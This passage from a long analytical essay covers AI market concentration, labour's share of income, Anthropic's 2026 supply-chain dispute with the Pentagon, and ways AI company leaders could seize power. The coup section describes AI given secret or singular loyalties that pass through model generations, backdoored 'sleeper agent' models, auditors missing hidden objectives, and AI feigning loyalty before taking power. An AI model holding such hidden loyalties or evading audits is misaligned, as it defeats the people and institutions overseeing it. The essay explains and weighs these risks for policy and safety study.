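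Naam is right about simple requests, but switching will be harder for a company whose AI agents have spent two years learning its accounts, customers and internal rules, unless the company can take those records with it. Easy switching also helps the weaker firms only while their products are nearly as good. If one system could do a year's work and the others a day's, customers could all move to the leader within a week.

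Open-weight models would lose much of their value as a check in the same situation. A four-month lag behind the leading models is a factor of 2 at the present pace, but about 1,000 if research goes ten times faster. The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies that can afford to give them away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta published its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising, and partly because its first model wasn't good enough to compete as a paid product.

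The evidence against a single winner is therefore strong for the market so far. It is much weaker for a market in which AI does most of the research, because every example of a rival catching up comes from a time when people did most of the research.

### Revenue beside world output

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Korinek and Vipra put the world economy at about $100 trillion in 2023. The two companies' combined revenue is less than 0.14% of that figure, and a slightly smaller share of today's economy, which has grown since.

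But AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of just $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. If OpenAI's revenue kept tripling each year from $70 billion, it would reach $10 trillion, a tenth of the 2023 world economy, in about four and a half years.

A small change in the assumption greatly changes the result. If the company's revenue grows by 200% in the first year and the growth rate halves every year after that, revenue levels off at about $1 trillion, or 1% of world output. The company would still be enormous, but it would not run the economy.

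Reaching $10 trillion would also require customers with $10 trillion to spend. Income from work makes up roughly half of world output, so one firm's revenue would have to equal about a fifth of that income, unless AI created a great deal of new income first. The firm would need enough chips and electricity to do the work, and rivals would have to fail to undercut it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as writing better algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy pays for. A 180-fold lead in narrow capabilities might bring a much smaller lead in broad ones.

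Revenue is an imperfect measure of economic power. It overstates a firm's share of output, because much of the money goes to chip makers and electricity companies. It can also understate the firm's influence. Vipra and Korinek warn that a company whose model is used in banks, hospitals and law firms could favour some customers over others, or enter its customers' industries. The leading firm could even stop selling its best system and use it to compete with its former customers.

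### Who would earn the income

When a company replaces an accountant with an AI system, money that used to be a salary goes to the owners of the model, the chips and the data centre. If this happens widely, labour's share of income falls, even if total income rises.

Wages could hold up for a time because of "weak links", the tasks that AI can't yet do and that limit total output. Jones and Tonetti model this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1/2. If cognitive work makes up a third of the economy, automating all of it raises total income from 100 to 150. If AI suppliers compete, cognitive work becomes almost free, and nearly all of the 150 goes to the people who do the remaining tasks, up from 67 before. Electricians and nurses could do very well until displaced office workers retrained and competed with them.

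This good result depends on competition. A single supplier of AI could charge slightly less than the salaries it replaced and so keep most of what office workers used to earn, which was a third of income. The electrician's customers would then have little extra to spend, and more people would compete for her job. Wages, even in jobs that no machine can do, therefore depend heavily on how many firms can supply the best AI.

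The protection also ends once robots can wire houses and care for patients. After that, people without shares or land would depend on taxes, public funds or other ways of spreading the gains.

Employment figures show little of this so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If productivity means output per worker, these forecasts imply that employment would fall by about 0.6%.

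In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers by AI in the United States, but young workers may be an exception. The economists found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Other causes may account for part of the gap, but it is an early sign one would expect if companies were using AI for work they used to give to beginners.

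### Larger firms with fewer people in charge

AI could also concentrate control in companies that use it but don't build it. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people. A shopkeeper knows things about her customers that she could never fully explain to a ministry. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case, because it turns more local knowledge into data and lets a head office process far more of it.

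They compare a chain whose headquarters owns all *N* branches with one whose managers own their branches. Headquarters can handle only *K* branches at once. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and a manager working alone gets a share α of the value that the same effort has with headquarters' help. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

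With 100 branches and an α of 0.3, if headquarters can handle 20 branches, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 6.5 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a factor of just over 1.3 is enough.

Something like this happened in retailing long before language models. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to head office by satellite, and managers there decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms which invest heavily in information technology increase their sales more than their staff, so a company could become dominant while employing few people.

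Those figures are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise simply because efficient firms win customers. National figures can also mislead, because a town may gain more chain stores to choose from while the country loses independent shops.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. People still read a customer's face better than machines do, rare situations leave little data to learn from, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, which can take more than 20 minutes to arrive. Laws on privacy, competition and professional licensing can also keep decisions with local people. AI systems can also be bad managers. When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop, Claude lost money and made some absurd choices.

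*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches a different result in another theoretical model, where making AI better at individual tasks doesn't change the best size for a firm. Size depends instead on how well the firm's people and machines coordinate. The two models conflict less than they seem to, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's headquarters gains from AI by coordinating more branches. AI that only wrote better contracts or designed better engines could be as useful to a small firm as to a large one, but AI that could oversee 10,000 branches at once would mainly help a company that already had them or could afford to buy them.

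## A firm against its government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Even a company that dominates its market must deal with its government, which may be both its regulator and its customer. In 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from federal business because the company would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. This is the best documented conflict so far between a state and a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

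### The contract and the two refusals

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

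Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon demanded permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. In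 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered an "any lawful use" clause for every AI contract, including those with Anthropic's rivals.

### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, while acknowledging that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

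At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

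OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In an internal memo that a news site claimed to have obtained, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The Pentagon kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

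### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, both meant to stop people from tampering with technology the government buys. The laws define a supply-chain risk slightly differently, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| Law | Who must pose the risk | Broadest verb in the definition | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
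| Section 3252 (2010) | "an adversary" | "subvert" | Designation unlawful (California, 27 August) |
| Section 4713 (2018) | "any person" | "manipulate" | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (Washington, 25 September) |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no hearing beforehand. She also found that section 3252 did not allow the Pentagon to forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

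The appeals court in Washington took a broader view of section 4713. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority read "manipulates" to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the developer's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the section to cover threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

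The two courts also saw the facts differently. Lin found that Anthropic can't change a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The refusals that the government repeatedly cited came from a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version. The Washington majority is right that whoever trains a model influences what it will refuse, and a commander might discover a refusal at a critical moment. But this is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

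The majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. But it is hard to believe that publicity played no part, since Michael's memo justifying the designation gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason. The refusal clearly mattered too, because Amodei had campaigned publicly on AI safety for years and the government punished him only after he turned down its terms.

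The surviving designation is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and out of work that contractors do for it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report that use and end it. Whether the ban also covers a contractor's payroll department, for example, depends on the case.

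On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, but a split panel and a conflicting ruling in California also make a rehearing more likely than usual.

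### What else a government can do to a developer

A government in a dispute with a supplier can ordinarily buy from someone else, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to do so. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of its annualised revenue in July 2026. The supply-chain designation was an unusual measure that threatened far more revenue because it also affected Anthropic's other customers.

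Export controls could hurt a developer more than losing a contract would. The US Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this requirement to the parameters of the most advanced closed models, though the Trump administration dropped the rule in May. A strict version of such a rule could cut a developer off from many of its foreign customers.

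The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them first. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it, so no court has decided whether it could have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions. The act's regulations allow a company to reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that the two restrictions were part of those terms.

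Nationalisation is the most drastic option. The US government ran the country's railways during the First World War. But when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, and investors valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars when it went public in November 2026. Nationalisation would give the government the data centres and the models, but the researchers could resign.

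### Who decides what the military may do

The government argues that the president and his appointees answer to voters while a software supplier doesn't, and that a general facing a missile attack should not have to ask a company for permission. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that the company's terms also barred battlefield management and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two restrictions in the court record. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the argument was mostly about who would have the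 final say.

Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse to sell for uses it considers unsafe or a threat to civil liberties. The company knows better than its customers where its models fail. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also doubts that the word "lawful" offers enough protection, because surveillance law predates systems that could search and combine records on millions of people.

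These positions are compatible as long as the government can switch suppliers and the company can refuse to supply it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a Trump-aligned think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That objection is fair when a supplier tries to add conditions later, but it is weaker here because the Pentagon was already using Claude under both restrictions when it asked Anthropic to remove them.

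The government's argument about democracy is also incomplete, because Congress is elected too and could permit or forbid both uses by law. A law would be a better basis than a company's terms of service or a secretary's memo. Until Congress passes one, the Pentagon's own lawyers will decide much of what counts as lawful, often in secret. The company has a similar problem, since nobody elected Amodei and his successor might draw different lines. He seems aware of this, as Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies have gained.

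The Washington ruling gives the government an advantage in any similar dispute. Henderson warned that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics company that refuses to send its staff into a war zone without protection would also count as a supply-chain risk.

### Who needed whom

The government hurt Anthropic quickly. Several agencies blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and others followed within a week. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Lin suspended the measures after 27 days, but the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States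 Department of War*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A loss of $5 billion would be painful but survivable, at about 8% of its annualised revenue in July. The designation was still in force on 19 November, when the company raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, the largest sum any listing had brought in, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

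The government also needed Anthropic. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, and he threatened the company with prosecution if it did not help in the meantime. American forces continued to use Claude in operations against Iran. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public.

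Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. It could also simply mean that they needed the product but distrusted its maker. That would have given the Pentagon good reason to look for a second supplier, and it found one the same day, so its dependence on Anthropic was short-lived.

Segal, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concludes that AI companies and the state lack a productive and predictable balance of power. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, about 33 times what the US government budgeted for non-military AI research in 2025. The companies also understand the technology better than their regulators do. Segal wants the government to build strong relations with them, and warns that politicising the relationship could make other countries distrust American AI. AFPI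 rejects the idea of a balance, at least in wartime, because it thinks only officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war. Segal's figures show that the government depends on private companies for progress in AI, but not that any one company is indispensable.

### If only one firm had a superintelligent system

Claude had close competitors throughout the dispute, so we can only infer what would happen without them. The government would probably lose most of its leverage as a buyer. Hegseth could tell Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, but a government that banned the only superintelligent system would mainly harm itself. Contractors would have no equivalent to switch to and would press for exemptions.

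The government would then have a stronger reason to compel the company to cooperate. In the same meeting, Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic and to conscript it, and without a second supplier, only conscription would get him what he wanted. Seizing the company might also become more practical. Today a government that took over an AI developer would need its researchers to stay, but a superintelligent system could do much of their work.

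The state would still have physical power over a company with a better model. Data centres need land and a great deal of electricity, and the state can arrest their owners. A company could weaken this power by moving copies of its system abroad or by using the system to gain political influence, but both would take time, and it would have to act before the government noticed.

Superintelligence would also strengthen both sides' cases. If the armed forces relied on a single system for planning, intelligence and cyber operations, the company that trained it could limit what an elected government could do. But a government with unrestricted use of such a system could watch a whole population without thousands of analysts, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. Even if the government seized the system, the system would still refuse whatever the company had trained it to refuse, and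 officials would have to find someone they trusted to remove those refusals.

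## Could the leaders of one firm take political power?

A government can arrest the head of a powerful AI company only if police officers obey the order. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, and on the workers whose taxes pay for them. Company leaders likewise depend on their staff, who can resign or talk to a journalist. In *These Parchment Barriers*, the first post on the blog of a research team at OpenAI, Dean Ball argues that AI could end this dependence. If machines did the fighting, the paperwork and most of the taxable work, whoever controlled them would need hardly anyone's consent.

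Power becomes concentrated when control over important decisions shifts to a few people who answer to nobody else. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call it extreme when AI helps a few people gain power, they use it to disempower most of the population, and nobody can later reverse the result. Neither a company that only grew very rich nor a coup that collapsed within a week would meet that definition.

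### Why coups need so many people

Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If those chances are independent, the plot has about a one in 23,000 chance of staying secret. If it needs only ten people, its chance of staying secret is about 90%.

Coup plotters tell most of their soldiers nothing until the day of the coup, and then have to win them over. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, describes a coup as a coordination problem in which each officer wants to be on the side the others will join. Plotters therefore rush to the radio station to announce that they have already won. If the soldiers were robots built to obey one person, that person would not have to persuade them to join.

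*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) estimates that if AI systems were as efficient as human brains, the biggest AI company could have a workforce equal to 5 million to 50 billion people by 2030. The paper cites a projection that the company will be able to run about 10^23 computing operations a second by then. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Each would work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as an American employee.

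About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The company would have a quarter as many workers at the low end of the range and 2,500 times as many at the high end. We can infer little from such a wide range about what the company could do, although even 5 million experts working for one boss would be unprecedented. The argument also depends on AI far beyond today's, including robots that can replace soldiers.

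### AI that obeys one person

Developers could build AI systems that put one person's orders above everything else, a trait Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. This could begin without a plot. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without specifying which comes first, so the robots may later carry out an illegal order.

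Human officials sometimes refuse such orders. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than obey. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals alarmed the country, and Nixon resigned ten months later. An AI official loyal only to the president would have dismissed the prosecutor at once, without any public protest.

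Developers can train their systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2026 requires this, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But whoever controls the training can remove such a rule. It is also hard to write a rule that covers a constitutional crisis, when a court and a president disagree about what is lawful and the AI system may have only the information its operators have given it.

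An army that bought robots from several suppliers would be harder to take over, because a plotter who controlled one supplier's robots would face the others. Armies also want weapons that obey their own commanders, so the head of an AI company would have to hide whom the robots really obeyed.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would seem to serve its owner while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create one. In their scenario, AI systems first replace most of the people who build new models. The head of the company then tells those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on to them. Eventually, the government and the armed forces buy one of these later models.

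Part of this is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. But those models had only learned a fixed response to a cue, whereas a system that could stage a coup would have to stay loyal to its secret master in situations nobody had foreseen. Davidson and colleagues say that building such a loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult with the AI of 2025.

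In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's secret aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way it was graded, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, the only team that could not examine the model's inner workings or its training data, failed. This supports Davidson and colleagues' worry that outside auditors will miss a hidden loyalty if the company limits what they can see.

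A hidden loyalty also has to survive every new generation of models. If an independent check of each generation has a 50% chance of finding it, the chance that it gets through five generations is about 3%. If all the checks share the same weakness, that chance stays near 50%, and it could be higher if the company's own compromised AI helped with the audits. Auditors would therefore do better to use different methods and another developer's AI.

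The plotter also takes a risk, because he has to trust a system that he has trained to deceive everybody else. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a coup could succeed with AI that was only pretending to be loyal, and that the AI could then take power from the plotters.

### Exclusive access and dependence on one company

The head of a company could restrict the newest system to himself and a few colleagues by saying, perhaps truthfully, that it was too dangerous to share. Davidson and colleagues think such a group could have the system design weapons, plan a political campaign or hack into military robots, without involving ordinary employees who might expose the plan. The group might not need a large force, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

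Cotra argues that a company could also become powerful because everyone needed its protection. Software developers already use AI to find and repair flaws before an attacker's AI finds them. Auditors may soon need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, and police forces may need it to stop hostile drones. If AI takes over AI research, a company a few months ahead could have systems that no rival's AI can defend against. The police and the army would then have to rely on that company's AI to protect them from it. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, Cotra writes, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government.

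Computer security comes closest to this today. Noah Smith notes in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that when attackers use a very powerful model, defenders probably have to buy one at least as good, which could make the top developers very rich. But in 2026 OpenAI came close to matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks, so defenders soon had a second supplier.

A defender doesn't always need the best AI. A government could require repairs to its most important software to come with formal proofs, which a simple program like Lean's kernel can check. This wouldn't help it decide whether a news report was propaganda.

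Most developers also depend on other companies. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. This can concentrate power, as they say, but it also weakens a developer that rents its computers, because the owner can switch them off. Google is in a stronger position because it trains its own models in its own data centres.

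### Power without a coup

A company's leaders could also gain political power legally, by spending money. Mukunda writes in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian version of his Bloomberg column, that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. At its July 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every four hours. Companies and executives backed different candidates, so they were partly spending against each other. If there were only one rich AI company, it would not face that opposition.

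Mukunda compares the AI companies to the East India Company, founded in London in 1600. It won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. Its army grew to about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money. The company shows that a private firm can rule a large country, but it ruled India, not Britain. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the British government took over its lands and army.

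*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, and *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Drago and Laine, describe how ordinary people could lose influence without anyone plotting against them. Governments look after their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes. Drago and Laine take their title from the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil to neglect their people. The United States gets more than four-fifths of its federal revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls. If AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, the government would have less reason to keep its people healthy, educated and content.

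80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes an invented scenario in which the leaders of one firm have taken political power by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger involving the largest AI company, but the proposal fails after economic models that run on the company's own technology predict collapse if the merger is blocked. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the article, described another version in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In that version, elections continue and voters are happy because they are getting richer, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment.

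People can lose economic value and still keep political influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. But a vote has force only if officials and soldiers respect the result, and AI might replace them. 80,000 Hours points out that elections every few years may be too slow to steer a country that AI is changing very fast.

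Many governments that depend on oil revenue have nationalised the firms that pump the oil, and a government that depended on AI revenue would be tempted to do the same to the AI company.

### Talking people into it

AI could also help a company's leaders win support. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, which makes the result more convincing than survey answers would be. The finding counts only partly against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interest, because donors may be glad they gave.

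An earlier study by Hackenburg and others, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), suggests that models' persuasive skill comes more from training and instructions than from greater size or tailoring the message to the listener. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

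If this holds for more advanced systems, the company with the most intelligent AI will have only a modest advantage in persuasion, because its rivals can train their own models to persuade. Its larger advantage may be its audience, since hundreds of millions of people already take their questions to a popular chatbot, while canvassers have to find people willing to listen. Both studies measured the effect of conversations in an experiment, so neither shows what a chatbot could do over years, or against opponents with chatbots of their own.

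### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November 2026 post by a pseudonymous writer, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points of that, or roughly a third. The post first appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that also published *AI-Enabled Coups*.

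Routes in which a president or other national leader takes part make up more than half of the 23%. In the likeliest two, either an authoritarian state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or a democracy's elected leader forms an alliance with a top AI company. A company is less likely to take power alone, mainly because its own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. An alliance removes that obstacle, since the person who should stop the company is helping it. It also gives the politician an AI system that rivals cannot match and the company legal cover.

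These figures apply only if superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Anyone who doubts either condition would get lower figures. For example, someone who gives superintelligence a 70% chance, and alignment a 50% chance if it arrives, would get 0.7 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 8% for all the routes together and just under 3% for those led by a company. These lower figures exclude anything that might happen if alignment failed, including AI systems taking power for themselves.

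The estimates rest almost entirely on judgement. nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model, and the model's inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can reveal inconsistencies, but it adds no evidence. There is also no useful historical rate to start from, because coups in mature democracies are extremely rare and no company has ever staged one.

The agreement among these sources also shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because Hadshar helped to write *AI-Enabled Coups*, wrote the 80,000 Hours article and commented on a draft by Stead and Hobbs. According to 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people work on the problem. The ranking of the routes seems more reliable than the percentages, since it depends on the fairly solid observation that governments, unlike companies, have armies.

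### Critics of the companies, and of the state

Some critics think talk about superintelligence is itself a way of gaining power. James O'Sullivan argued in the magazine Noema that such talk serves a political purpose for the companies that promote it, by making their plans look inevitable and drawing attention away from the harm AI does now. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while they seek more influence over regulation. *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, an article in a partisan newsletter, makes a similar charge from a libertarian position, but accepts that most people who give such warnings are sincere.

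We can't judge whether a warning is true from a company's motive for giving it. But these critics have identified a real danger, which should also concern people who study AI-enabled coups. Rules that only the richest companies can afford to follow would leave fewer developers, and Davidson and colleagues consider a coup much more likely when there is only one. Cotra sees a conflict, because a close race between several companies would stop any one of them from dominating but leave each less time to make its systems safe.

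Others expect power to stay spread out. Smith quotes the economist Jason Furman, who called the leading edge of AI "fiercely competitive", though Smith himself thought in 2026 that two giants were pulling ahead. 80,000 Hours lists several ways the danger could fade. Progress through automated research might stall and let slower companies catch up, or consumers might get AI good enough to make up for differences in their own abilities. AI could also make direct democracy easier by gathering and combining the preferences of millions of people. These outcomes are all plausible, but most depend on ordinary people getting systems nearly as good as those the companies keep for themselves.

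A third group fears the state more than it fears companies. Anton Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that governments have always taken control of technology that threatened their monopoly on violence, and will do the same with AI. He points to American officials who are considering limits on open-weight models and moving AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. One of Cotra's readers objected to her essay on the same grounds, and thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering a government. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits this view better than it fits Cotra's. Still, a president who took over the leading system would have an army as well as the same exclusive access that Cotra fears a chief executive could have.

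### What the company leaders say

The people who might gain this power have talked about it for years. In a 2017 email that came out during a later lawsuit, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that the company existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He warned that the structure Musk wanted would give Musk a path to absolute control.

When a television interviewer asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." Two months later, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he listed those he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies last, and admitted that including AI companies was awkward for the head of one. He wrote that these companies could use their products to brainwash their customers.

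Altman said in June 2023 that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, himself included. "The board can fire me," he added. "I think that's important." The board fired him that November. He was back within five days, after more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The threat worked because OpenAI could not run without those employees. If AI systems had been doing nearly all the work, the outcome would have depended on whether they took orders from Altman or the board.

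## Who may build such systems, and who checks the builders

If employees can no longer stop a chief executive by threatening to leave, someone else needs the power to do it. By late 2026, American politicians and researchers were discussing four main ways to provide that check.

| Approach | Who decides | What the checks cover | What follows a failure | Effect on power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
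| Self-policing | The company | Its own safety controls | Embarrassment, perhaps lawsuits | Very little |
| Legal duties | Legislators, regulators and auditors | Safety plans, incidents and sometimes the model itself | Fines, sometimes an order to withdraw the model | Some outside scrutiny of the largest firms |
| Prohibition | Congress and a new federal department | Plans before development, models before release | Refusal of approval, up to 20 years in prison | Restrains companies but gives the department great power |
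| Limits on the firm's own advantage | Legislators and an outside verifier | Who can use the model and whom it obeys | Nobody has specified this | Tackles the problem directly |

### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the accord as a single page with four layers of checks. Companies will monitor their models during training and use, especially for skills in hacking and in making biological or chemical weapons. An internal team will make sure the monitoring works, and an independent auditor will assess it. The team and the auditor will report to an independent committee of the board.

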